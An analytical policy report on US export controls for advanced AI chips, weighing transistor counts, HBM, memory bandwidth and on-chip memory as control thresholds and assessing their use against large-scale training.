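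In its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade group, asked BIS to exclude "dummy" transistors from the count. These transistors only keep the surface uniform during manufacture. The rule requires firms to count "both active and passive" transistors, which suggests that dummies are included.

### Small dies in one package

Chip designers could easily evade a limit on each die by splitting a large chip into several small ones, so the rule adds up the transistor counts of all the advanced logic dies in the final package. Three dies of 12 billion transistors each would pass separately, but a package containing all three has 36 billion and fails.

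Huawei's Ascend 910C, the successor to the 910B, puts two of the 910B's dies in one package. Outside estimates put the area of each die at about 665 square millimetres. Multiplying that by 91 million transistors per square millimetre gives about 61 billion transistors for one die and 121 billion for two. A single die would have failed this quick test, though a count from the layout file would have been lower.

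This approach relies on someone trustworthy knowing the final package, but a foundry needs the packaging firm's attestation before it can ship the dies, when the package doesn't exist yet. The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that the attestation can't be accurate at that stage because the packaging firm can only describe what it plans to build. The association also pointed out that a company that only tests chips can't confirm a transistor count, although the rule lets such companies apply for approval.

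The rule counts transistors in each package separately, so five packages of 29 billion transistors each would pass, even if the buyer mounted all five on one board. The packages might still be restricted because of their performance density, but the foundry's attestation doesn't cover that.

### What changed in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned that, from April 13, 2026, chip designers would have authorized status only if they had applied for approval, and that this status would lapse 180 days after the application. Days before the deadline, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the delay to add about 20 approved designers. A company that applied on the last day would lose its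 authorized status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS had approved it by then.

The November 2026 rule made a much larger change. The National Law Review explains that foundries and packaging firms can no longer overcome the presumption by attesting to a transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in certain countries. These are the five newly controlled countries and any country that the United States lists for national-security, missile-technology or arms-embargo reasons. The designer itself must be approved or authorized. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents the rule as a way to oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

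Chinese designers cannot qualify as either, because the January 2025 rule excluded companies based in arms-embargoed countries from both. BIS reasoned that such companies could be pressured to give foundries false information. All three routes are now closed to them, so a foundry needs a licence to send them an advanced logic chip of any size.

| | Before November 19, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
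|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized designer | Designer attests to TPP and performance density | Same |
| Chinese designer, package under the limit | Foundry or approved packaging firm attests to the count | Licence needed |
| Israeli designer without approval, package under the limit | Authorized status not available, but a count was enough | Licence needed where the presumption leads to one |
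| Chip in 3A090.a from a designer neither approved nor authorized | Worldwide licence requirement on paper, under the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule | Licence needed for every destination |

Holland & Knight singles out Israel because its designers can't qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

The effects reached beyond AI chips. TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including smartphone chips, while they applied for licences, according to Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The XRING O1, a phone processor designed by the Chinese company Xiaomi and made by TSMC, has 19 billion transistors, far below the limit. Exame reports that the US government is expected to license consumer chips but that waiting for approval could cause serious delays. TSMC also reportedly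 held shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it reviewed their compliance, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC hasn't confirmed this.

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the loss of the packaging route as a blow to Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms, and says the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. The rule does make this harder. A shell company in Singapore or Malaysia loses the transistor-count routes regardless of who owns it, and one in a country outside the lists loses them if its parent is Chinese. But the foundry has to find out who the parent is, and no measurement of the silicon will reveal that. For these designers, BIS now in effect relies on the customer's identity rather than a property of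 the chip.

### How well the transistor count works

A foundry can measure a die's transistor count well, and the count is permanent, but it is a weaker indicator of TPP. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and 80 billion transistors, or about 198 TPP per billion. At that rate, a chip would reach the 4,800 threshold with about 24 billion transistors, and one at the 30 billion limit would have a TPP of about 5,900. Small chips may have a lower TPP per transistor, because memory and link interfaces take up a larger share of them, but any that matched the H100's rate could exceed the threshold while staying under the transistor limit.

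Groq's first accelerator, made on a 14-nanometre process, has 26.8 billion transistors and no HBM, so a packaging firm could truthfully attest that it is under the transistor limit. But Groq rates it at 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 6,000 and puts it in 3A090.a. The attestation only removes the presumption that the chip is controlled, so a foundry that knew the chip's speed would presumably still need a licence, though it could not tell this from the transistor count alone.

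The performance-density test covers even smaller chips. A chip with the H100's design needs only about 8 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600 at a performance density of 19.4, which is enough to fall under 3A090.a. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt all chips under 10 billion transistors, arguing that they were unlikely to be used for AI training. This is probably true of chips on sale today, but a chip designed to fit the exemption could still meet the control list's definition. The association also offered a narrower exemption that would not apply to chips with HBM or direct connections to other dies, which would remove much of the risk.

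A chip can also have a high transistor count for harmless reasons. The die in the RTX 4090, a gaming chip, has about 76 billion transistors. This causes little trouble when the designer is approved, because its datasheet is enough to settle whether the chip is controlled. It is a much bigger problem for a small designer that BIS hasn't vetted.

A fixed transistor limit also becomes outdated quickly. Apple's basic laptop chip went from 16 billion transistors in 2020 to 28 billion in 2024, about 15% more each year. The limit for packages without HBM rises from 30 to 40 billion between 2026 and 2029, or about 10% a year, so more and more ordinary computer chips will exceed it.

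The transistor count is hardest to defend on independence, because foundries and packaging firms earn money from the chips they vouch for. TSMC, Samsung and Intel can each make a die, package it and attest to it. BIS trusts these firms because a foundry knows for certain what it has packaged itself, and because the US government has vetted the approved packaging firms. A packaging firm that didn't make the die also has to trust what it is told about the manufacturing process. If it treated a 7-nanometre die as a 16-nanometre one, its transistor estimate would be about a third of the right figure. No outside laboratory samples these dies, although one must sample H200 shipments to China.

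### How well HBM works as a sign

HBM is easier to verify than the transistor count. A packaging firm knows when it attaches a memory stack, and memory makers sell the stacks separately from processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make 97% of the supply, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), so a regulator could compare their sales with the number of stacks that packaging firms report using.

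HBM is also a good indicator of a chip built for decode or large-scale training, because ordinary electronics rarely need so much bandwidth, although the first product to use it, in 2015, was a gaming GPU. The absence of HBM is much less informative. Groq's chip did not use it, and in September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a data-centre chip for prefill that uses GDDR7 instead. A rule that treated chips without HBM as not for AI would therefore miss chips built for prefill, the phase that depends most on computing speed.

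Buyers can remove HBM from a package if the packaging firm attaches it loosely. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly sold packages in which Samsung HBM was only loosely joined to a very simple processor, so that buyers in China could take it off. Such a processor would easily have passed a transistor count, and the export rules for HBM don't cover stacks in a package whose main function is processing. SemiAnalysis judged from the companies' revenues that the trade had since stopped. AI Frontiers proposes that BIS warn packaging firms about orders that make the memory easy to remove. Packaging firms are well placed to notice such orders because they can see when a customer pairs expensive memory with a processor too weak to use it.

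### On-chip memory in the layout file

The transistor count sets a loose upper limit on on-chip memory. Each byte of SRAM takes 48 transistors, so a package with fewer than 30 billion transistors can hold at most 625 MB, even if it contains nothing else. Groq's chip has 230 MB, which uses about 11 billion transistors, or 41% of its total. The count can't be used to tell such a chip from one that uses the same transistors for arithmetic.

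A foundry could make that distinction from the same file. SRAM on a die usually consists of a few standard cells repeated millions of times, and the foundry often supplies those cells itself, so design-checking software could count them as it counts transistors. The count would give the chip's built-in capacity, including any cache that the maker later switches off. An outside laboratory has to destroy a chip to get a less precise figure. BIS would have to override contracts that forbid the analysis. A designer might also object to revealing how it divides up its die, but a single total for the whole chip would reveal little that a die photograph doesn't.

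## Do memory properties predict AI performance better than computing speed?

Memory bandwidth predicts how fast a chip writes text for a few users much better than TPP does, but TPP better predicts how fast it reads prompts. On-chip memory capacity predicts neither speed across today's very different designs. A foundry could count a chip's on-chip memory exactly, but the count would help BIS only if it predicted how well the chip runs AI models.

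### The balance between computing speed and memory

In the roofline model, P is a chip's peak computing speed and B is its memory bandwidth. Memory bandwidth limits any task that performs fewer than P ÷ B operations per byte, and peak computing speed limits the rest.

*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) pairs this ratio with P ÷ S, where S is memory capacity. P ÷ B shows how much of a chip's computing speed a task can use. P ÷ S shows how much computing speed a buyer pays for with each gigabyte of memory, which matters because the model's size determines how many gigabytes the buyer needs. Yuan and Long are arguing for one company's decode chip, which has little computing speed and a lot of ordinary memory, but their ratios come from manufacturers' datasheets. The table adds the H20, with ratios calculated from its TPP, bandwidth and 96 GB of memory.

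| Chip | Memory | P ÷ B (operations per byte) | Users needed to keep the arithmetic busy | P ÷ S (trillion operations per second, per GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 591 | 148 | 12.4 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 584 | 146 | 12.5 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 412 | 103 | 7.0 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 493 | 123 | 6.8 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 32 GB | 468 | 117 | 13.1 |
| DGX Spark (desktop AI computer) | 128 GB | 916 | 229 | 0.98 |
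| H20 | 96 GB | 74 | 19 | 1.5 |
| Groq LPU | 0.23 GB | 9 | 2 | 817 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 6 | 1 | 2,841 |

P ÷ B here uses the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, so the H100's figure is twice the 300 or so it would be with 16-bit numbers. The users column assumes 4-bit weights and a model that uses all its weights for every token. Serving one user then takes about four operations per byte read from memory, and each additional user adds four more because the chip reads the weights once for all users.

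The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has nearly the same balance between computing speed and memory as the H100, so neither ratio reliably separates gaming cards from data-centre chips. The H20 differs from the other GPUs because Nvidia reduced its computing speed to fit the export rules but kept its memory fast. Yuan and Long consider a chip well matched to decode if P ÷ B is below about 64 and P ÷ S is below about 1. No chip in the table meets both conditions, but the H20 comes closest.

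A rule based on ratios would also need an absolute threshold, because a chip with a hundredth of the H100's computing speed and a hundredth of its bandwidth would have the same P ÷ B.

### One model on four chips

Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each. To write one token for one user, a chip has to read all 70 GB, so its decode rate is at most

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ 70 GB

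Each token the model writes requires reading all 70 GB of its weights from memory, so the H100, with 3,350 GB/s of memory bandwidth, can write at most about 48 tokens per second, and the H20, with 4,000 GB/s, at most about 57. In prefill, each prompt token takes about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for every weight, so the limit is the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by 140 billion.

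| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Prefill, tokens per second at most | Decode for one user, tokens per second at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 2,100 | 57 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 14,100 | 48 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 14,100 | 69 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s | 32,100 | 114 |

Ranking these chips by TPP gives the right order for prefill but the wrong order for decode, since the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP but generates text more slowly. The H100 and H200 are an even cleaner comparison. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the H200 is better for inference, although the two chips have the same processor die and differ in their HBM. Because the die is the same, no test based on TPP or die area can tell them apart.

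Whether the H100 or the H20 finishes a request sooner depends on how long the prompt is relative to the answer. For a 4,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the H100 needs at least 0.3 seconds to read the prompt and 10.4 to write the answer, while the H20 needs at least 1.9 and 8.8. Both take just under 11 seconds in total. With a 20,000-token prompt and the same answer length, the H100 would take about 12 seconds and the H20 about 18. The H20 is faster when the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer, which is true of a lot of chat but not of an agent that reads whole code repositories. These ideal figures leave out the time for reading the key-value cache.

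TPP is also a flawed predictor because exporters calculate it from whichever bit length gives the highest result. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 is about 3.1 times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, where a doubling would be normal. Its 4-bit speed gives it a TPP of 56,000. On 8-bit numbers, the B300 does 4,500 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000, the same as the B200. A customer who runs 8-bit models therefore gets no more computing speed from the B300 than from the B200, even though its TPP is more than 50% higher. Manufacturers' peak figures also assume a boost clock that a GPU can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot.

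### Many users at once

Most operators serve several users at once on a data-centre chip. Each user needs a separate key-value cache, so the chip's memory limits how many users it can serve together. For Llama 3 70B, a 4,000-token conversation takes about 1.3 GB, calculated with Patel and Singh's cache formula. The H100 has 10 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 7 users. The H20 has room for about 20 and the H200 for 54.

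Memory capacity (S) and bandwidth (B) also determine the time per step. A chip with full memory needs S ÷ B to read everything once, which is about 24 milliseconds on both the H100 and the H20. The blog post *Entries for July 14, 2026* reports that this time has stayed around 20 milliseconds across many generations of HBM, and gives about 15 milliseconds for Nvidia's Rubin generation, which has 288 GB at 20 TB/s. So on chips with HBM, a limit on capacity and a limit on bandwidth would cover mostly the same products.

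| Chip | Users on one chip | Time per step | Tokens per second, one chip | Tokens per second, server of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 20 | 24 ms | 830 | 16,900 |
| H100 | 7 | 24 ms | 290 | 18,200 |
| H200 | 54 | 29 ms | 1,800 | 27,500 |

The single-chip column exaggerates the role of capacity, because the model barely fits on an H100. The last column assumes that eight chips share the work perfectly. Their pooled memory has room for hundreds of users' data, and at around 120 users computing speed replaces bandwidth as the H20 server's limit. The H100 server then pulls ahead, but by only 8%, despite having 6.7 times the TPP.

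Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, need even more simultaneous users to make full use of a chip's computing speed. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. The operator still has to hold all 671 billion in memory, but a batch of users is spread over many different experts, so each set of weights the chip reads from memory serves fewer users. Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 would need about 4,700 simultaneous users, 32 times as many as before, to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied. An eight-H100 server running the model produced 620 tokens per second in total, which used about 0.6% of its peak computing speed.

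Very large operators get around this by spreading the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds only a few and thousands of users keep them busy. DeepSeek's decode system uses 144 H800s and reaches 20 to 25% of peak. A 96-GPU cluster using the same approach generates 2,787 tokens per second per GPU. An H20 could not match that with 16-bit arithmetic, whatever its memory. Each token takes 74 billion operations, and the chip can perform at most 148 trillion per second, which limits it to 2,000 tokens per second. Computing speed matters more to a company with the customers and software for such a cluster than to one with a single server, and BIS can't tell from the chip which kind of company will get it.

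Software can outweigh any of these hardware differences. SemiAnalysis reported that the B300 produced about 1,000, 8,000 or 14,000 tokens per second running DeepSeek-R1 with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a 14-fold range that no datasheet figure would have shown. The slowest runs did not spread the model's experts across many chips, separate prefill from decode, or predict several tokens at a time.

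*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia's research arm, gives a similar list of limits using a model that isn't tied to any particular chip. It identifies memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay in synchronizing many chips as the basic bottlenecks in inference, and its subtitle adds computing speed. A rule that tests only one of the four leaves designers free to improve the other three.

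### Searching for the best chip that the rules allow

Ning and Wentzlaff, two computer architects at Princeton, worked out which parts of a chip's architecture the export rules constrain through limits on total processing performance (TPP), performance density and bandwidth to other chips. They then searched for designs that comply with the rules and found some that beat a restricted chip by 4% in prefill and 27% in decode.

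*LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a simulator from the same Princeton group, predicts with an average error of 4.1% how fast a chip design will run a language model. The 4% prefill gain is about the size of that error, so the result is close to a tie. Errors partly cancel when one simulator compares two similar designs, though, so the gain may still be real. The 27% gain is much harder to attribute to simulator error.

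Parity in prefill is the more surprising result, because a compliant chip has much less TPP than a chip like the H100. If it can still match a restricted chip in the phase that depends on computing speed, then either the restricted chip was not far above the control threshold or the rules allow designs that use more of their computing capacity.

Ning and Wentzlaff propose an "architecture-first" approach, in which regulators would combine the existing performance measures with limits on features of the chip's design. They judged combinations by how well they predict performance. If a regulator caps only TPP, the designs under the cap can still vary widely in how long they take to generate a token, because some have far more memory bandwidth than others. The cap alone therefore predicts performance poorly. Adding the right architectural limit narrows the spread by a factor of up to 42.4.

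That strongly supports using more than one property, but 42.4 is the best result, and the typical combination may do much worse. The figure also describes only the designs in the search. A chip with a very different design could meet all the same limits and still fall outside the narrow range, and such chips exist.

The roofline arithmetic suggests that DRAM bandwidth should narrow the spread in decode performance when a chip serves few users, since two chips with equal bandwidth have the same ceiling however fast their arithmetic. Prefill performance already tracks TPP, and the remaining variation comes from how fully a design uses its arithmetic units, which depends partly on whether its on-chip memory holds blocks large enough to keep them busy. On-chip memory might therefore be useful in a rule as a correction to TPP, but the case for using it as a replacement is much weaker, because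 the side of the block that fits grows only with the square root of the cache size.

A compliant design that relies on a very large cache also uses more electricity. In *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks*, Atmer, Yao and colleagues (2025) simulated inference with different amounts of SRAM, the memory used for cache, and different clock speeds. They found that the amount of SRAM largely determines total energy use in both prefill and decode.

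### What the density rule costs

Export limits on performance density give designers a reason to make chips bigger. Architects normally try to keep a die small because its area is a stand-in for manufacturing cost. Ning's dissertation, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), explains this and calls the export rules counterintuitive. In a 2025 talk on the same work, *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability*, Ning argued that existing policies make chips more expensive to manufacture.

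A rough calculation shows by how much. A chip with the H20's TPP of 2,368 escapes the lower tier only if its density is below 3.2, so it needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. At the H100's density of 19.4, the same computing speed would fit on 122. The larger die also fails more often. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024), a paper on building accelerators from several smaller dies, gives the share of working dies as

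Y = (1 + dA ÷ α)^(−α)

where d is the number of defects per unit of area, A is the area of the die and α describes how far defects cluster together. With one defect per 1,000 square millimetres and α set at 3, both plausible values, 89% of the small dies would work and 52% of the large ones. Each working large die would then cost about ten times as much as a working small one. Disabling faulty parts rescues many large dies, so the real penalty probably lies somewhere between that and the sixfold difference in area.

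Buyers pay for the extra silicon, including companies that wanted a small, cheap chip for a harmless purpose. The security benefit is smaller than it looks because the designer can fill the extra area with on-chip memory and make the chip faster.

The other side effect is on gaming cards. The rules now separate them from data-centre chips partly by how the seller designs and markets them. Ning and Wentzlaff propose that regulators instead set architectural limits that leave a card good at games but inherently poor at AI, which a laboratory could check without judging the seller's intent. The limits would have to apply to features that games don't need, and current cards suggest that such features will be hard to find. The RTX 5090 has much the same balance of arithmetic and memory as a data-centre GPU, and the RTX 4090's large cache helps make up for its slower GDDR memory.

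### Chips that keep the model on the die

Groq's first processor and Cerebras's WSE-3 keep model weights in on-chip memory, which is why their P ÷ B is below 10. Groq lists a bandwidth of 80 TB/s for its chip's 230 MB of memory, about 24 times the H100's bandwidth to HBM. If a row of Groq chips holds the 70 GB model and each chip reads its share in turn, one token takes at least 0.9 milliseconds. One user could then get at most about 1,100 tokens per second, before counting delays between chips, compared with 48 on an H100.

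Holding 70 GB takes about 300 Groq chips. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a rival design based on DRAM, reports that a model with 70 billion parameters needs four Cerebras wafers or hundreds of Groq processors. Yuan and Long estimate that DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits per weight would need about 1,700 Groq chips or nine Cerebras wafers. Each Groq chip can be cheap. SemiAnalysis estimated that a wafer for Groq's older process cost less than $6,000, against about $16,000 for the H100's, and that Nvidia also paid about $1,150 for the HBM on each H100. Needing 300 chips to hold one model cancels that cost advantage unless the operator can charge for the speed.

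Any threshold on computing speed would catch the WSE-3, which has a TPP of about 2 million by Yuan and Long's ratios. Groq's chip has a TPP of 6,000, only slightly above the 4,800 threshold. It has no DRAM, so its total DRAM bandwidth is zero, and no memory bandwidth test that BIS has used so far would catch it. It also has more arithmetic units than it needs to decode for a single user. A similar chip with the same memory and a quarter of the arithmetic units would have a TPP of 1,500, below every threshold in 3A090, and could still generate text almost as fast for a single user.

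A limit on on-chip memory looks like the obvious way to close that gap. The trouble is where to set it.

| Chip | On-chip memory | TPP | On-chip memory per unit of TPP | DRAM bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 116 MB | 15,832 | 7 KB | 3.35 TB/s |
| RTX 4090 | About 120 MB | 5,285 | 23 KB | 1 TB/s |
| Groq LPU | 230 MB | 6,000 | 38 KB | None |
| AMD MI300X | At least 288 MB | 20,919 | 14 KB | 5.3 TB/s |
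| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | About 2 million | 22 KB | None on the wafer |

An on-chip memory limit low enough to cover the H100 would also cover the RTX 4090, and one low enough to cover Groq's chip would also cover the MI300X, whose cache serves quite a different purpose. It would also cover ordinary server processors such as AMD's EPYC 9684X, which has 1,152 MB of L3 stacked cache, five times as much on-chip memory as Groq's chip. *Cache-Resident LLM Inference in GB-Scale Last-Level Caches* (2026) is about running language models from caches of that size, so there is some reason for concern about these processors, but most of them do work unrelated to AI.

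Dividing on-chip memory capacity by TPP does not solve the problem. The gaming card and the Cerebras wafer have almost the same ratio, at 23 and 22 KB per unit of TPP, even though they are very different chips. No single limit on on-chip capacity therefore suits both GPUs and chips that keep models on the die. A limit could serve as an extra test that applies only to processors without fast DRAM, but a maker could then avoid it by adding a modest DRAM interface.

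Designs in between are already appearing. *Inference Blindness*, from mtrajan's newsletter, describes the start-up MatX's plan to keep weights in SRAM and key-value caches in HBM. It also describes d-Matrix's Corsair, which does arithmetic inside 2 GB of SRAM and reportedly runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 30,000 tokens per second. Another start-up, Taalas, builds a chip around a single model, which takes about two months. Such a chip doesn't fetch its weights from ordinary memory, so a memory limit would barely apply to it. The chip would also be useless for running a different model.

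A better common measure may be how fast a chip can read a fixed amount of data, say 200 MB, wherever it stores that data. Groq's chip would score 80 TB/s, the MI300X up to about 17 from its large cache, the H100 3.35 and the RTX 4090 about 1. This ranking matches decode speed much better than a ranking by memory capacity does, and the measure treats SRAM and HBM alike. None of BIS's thresholds works this way. Like any benchmark, the test would establish only a chip's minimum speed, and designers could lower their scores by building caches just under 200 MB. The test would also need to cover systems made of hundreds of chips. BIS already adds up the figures of separately packaged chips on one circuit board, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but an operator can spread a model over hundreds of boards.

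A rule that limits only memory would miss chips built for prefill. Nvidia designed the Rubin CPX to strongly favour computing speed over memory bandwidth, as SemiAnalysis explains. The chip has about 2 TB/s of bandwidth, half the H20's, so it would pass a limit on memory bandwidth alone, although it was meant to be among the fastest chips at reading prompts. A buyer who could get prefill chips under a memory rule and decode chips under a computing rule could pair them in one data centre. BIS would need both limits, and would have to control any chip that exceeded either one.

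### How soon each limit would go out of date

Memory has improved more slowly than computing speed, and the size of the gap determines how much longer a limit on memory would last than one on computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted growth rates to the best Nvidia data-centre GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. The last two columns of the table project those rates forward.

| Property | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years | Years until a limit set at today's best chip is a tenth of the new best |
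|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit numbers | 68.7% | 1.32 years | 13.7 times | 4.4 |
| Off-chip memory capacity | 29.8% | 2.66 years | 3.7 times | 8.8 |
| Off-chip memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 2.68 years | 3.7 times | 8.9 |

If these trends continue, a memory limit would last about twice as long. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on processing data near memory, cites similar figures, with DRAM bandwidth growing by a factor of 1.6 and the memory capacity of a single chip doubling every two years.

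Recent chips don't follow the trend as closely. According to SemiAnalysis, the B100, an early Blackwell chip, had 77% more computing speed on 16-bit numbers than the H100, while memory bandwidth rose 135%, from 3.4 TB/s to as much as 8 TB/s in the Blackwell family. Yuan and Long's P ÷ B ratio barely changed, from 591 for the H100 to 584 for the B200. Rubin's 20 TB/s is six times the H100's bandwidth after four years, while the long-run rate would give less than three times. Something similar happened in 2016, when Nvidia's first GPU with HBM had more than twice the bandwidth of the best card in the previous generation. Anyone who sets a memory limit assuming that memory improves slowly may be relying on a period that has just ended.

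Nobody seems to have a reliable growth rate for on-chip memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues didn't estimate one, and note that studying on-chip components properly would require design details that vendors rarely share. The rate also depends heavily on the starting year. The L2 caches of Nvidia's main data-centre chips held 6 MB in 2017, 40 MB in 2020 and 50 MB in 2022, which gives a doubling time of 1.6 years measured from 2017 and six years measured from 2020. On-chip memory in Cerebras's chips grew from 18 GB in 2019 to 40 GB in 2021, but only to 44 GB in 2024.

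Physical limits are likely to slow the growth of on-chip memory on a single die. TSMC's smallest memory cell shrank by only about 5% between its 5-nanometre process and the first version of its 3-nanometre process, so most extra on-chip memory now requires more area. Stacked cache dies provide that area, which makes capacity more likely to grow in sudden jumps than steadily, and a fixed threshold works poorly with such jumps.

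Better software also makes a memory limit less effective, even on the same chips. Patel and Singh describe methods that compress a model's weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. At four bits, the 70 GB model shrinks to 35 GB, and the H20's maximum speed for one user doubles to 114 tokens per second, the same as a B200's at eight bits. Newer models also have smaller key-value caches. Llama 2 7B needs 2.1 GB for a 4,000-token conversation, while Llama 3 8B needs about 0.5 GB because groups of its attention heads share keys and values. A method that DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model cuts the cache to roughly a tenth of the size the original design needs.

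## Can memory design keep exported chips out of large-scale training?

Memory design can make a chip slower and harder to train with. But a limit on each chip's memory would rarely stop a large training run, because such runs already use many more chips than they need to hold the model. Limits on the connections between chips more closely track the difference between training a model and running it, although better training methods may make these limits less effective.

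### Three kinds of reallocation

| Reallocation | Example | Main obstacle for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards used for AI | RTX 4090s in a data centre | Little memory per card and slow links between cards |
| Chips sold for running models used for training | Nvidia H20 | Low computing speed |
| Small installations joined into a large cluster | Several sites with a few thousand H20s each | Slow links between sites |

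*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and connected them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service. Nvidia lets its data-centre GPUs exchange data directly across a network, but its drivers block this between gaming cards, so the data has to pass through the host computer. The block is only in software, and in June 2024 a startup published modified drivers that restored direct exchange on the RTX 4090, according to *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie).

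US rules already require exporters to get a licence to send many chips to China, including ones below the 3A090 thresholds, if the buyer will use them in a "supercomputer". BIS defines this as a system that reaches 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, or 100 on 64-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated in April 2025 that about 2,700 H20s reach the 32-bit limit and fit easily within that volume. Three Chinese companies had just ordered about 1.3 million H20s, enough for nearly 500 clusters just under the limit. Testing a chip before export can't show whether the buyer will stay under the limit, because that depends on floor plans and cabling.

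### How much memory training takes

A chip that runs a model needs one copy of the weights, at one or two bytes each. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight as a 16-bit number;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which tells the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) how to change it;
- 4 bytes for a more exact 32-bit copy of the weight, so that rounding doesn't wipe out small changes;
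- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the common optimizer AdamW keeps.

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs

70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 GB

Mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, not counting activations. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 GB, which is 16 times as much as its weights take up when it runs with 8-bit weights. That fills at least 12 chips with 96 GB each, or 47 with 24 GB. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 10,700 GB at the same rate.

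Computing speed sets a separate minimum on the number of chips. According to IFP, the training run for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model reportedly used 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The last column of the table shows how many chips could finish a run of that size in 60 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Memory | Chips to hold a 70-billion-parameter model | Chips to hold DeepSeek-V3 | Chips to finish the run in 60 days |
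|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 47 | 448 | 5,100 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 14 | 135 | 1,700 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 12 | 112 | 11,400 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 77 | 1,700 |

For every chip in the table, a training cluster needs many more chips for speed than for memory. If a rule halved the H100's memory, the number needed to hold DeepSeek-V3 would double to about 270, still far below the 1,700 needed for speed. Memory would determine the size of the cluster only if each H100 had less than about 6 GB, a quarter of what an RTX 4090 has.

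The 16 bytes per parameter leave out activations, the intermediate results that a chip keeps for the backward pass, so the true minimum is higher. A capacity limit would still burden the smallest users most. A university group training the 70-billion-parameter model would need two servers of eight 96 GB chips but six servers of eight 24 GB chips. A company with thousands of chips would have enough memory with either chip.

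Developers can also reduce the 16 bytes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training most of a model with the Muon optimizer, which keeps one running average instead of two. That would reduce the total to about 12 bytes. The same training system saves memory by recalculating some activations when it needs them instead of storing them, though this takes more computing time.

Training can also keep some of its data in the host computer's ordinary memory. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 25,600 GB, which would fill 400 processors at the 64 GB each that the institute lists. Moving the optimizer's averages and the 32-bit weights to the host leaves about 4 bytes per parameter on the chips, which would fill 100 processors.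 The transfers take time, so the institute's program updates one block of weights while it fetches the next.

### What splitting a model costs

Developers divide a model that doesn't fit on one chip in several ways, usually at once:

- Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across chips, which then have to combine partial results in every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of chips, which pass their results along.
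- Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to its experts and back.
- Data parallelism gives each group a copy of the model and its own share of the text, and the groups combine their gradients at every step.

When each chip has less memory, a model has to be split across more chips, which increases the traffic between them. With only 64 GB per processor, the Shenzhen team at first had to split the matrices of DeepSeek-V4-Pro four ways, and communication took 52.2% of the processors' time.

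| Traffic | Share of communication time |
|---|---|
| Combining partial results and gradients | 48.4% |
| Passing results between groups of layers | 36.7% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 14.5% |

Groups with less work spent some of that time waiting for the others. The team then split the attention layers only two ways, overlapped communication with arithmetic and rewrote slow programs. Together, these changes raised training speed from 11.67% to 34.22% of the chips' peak. The gain doesn't measure how much small memory slowed training, since part of it came from better programs for the arithmetic itself.

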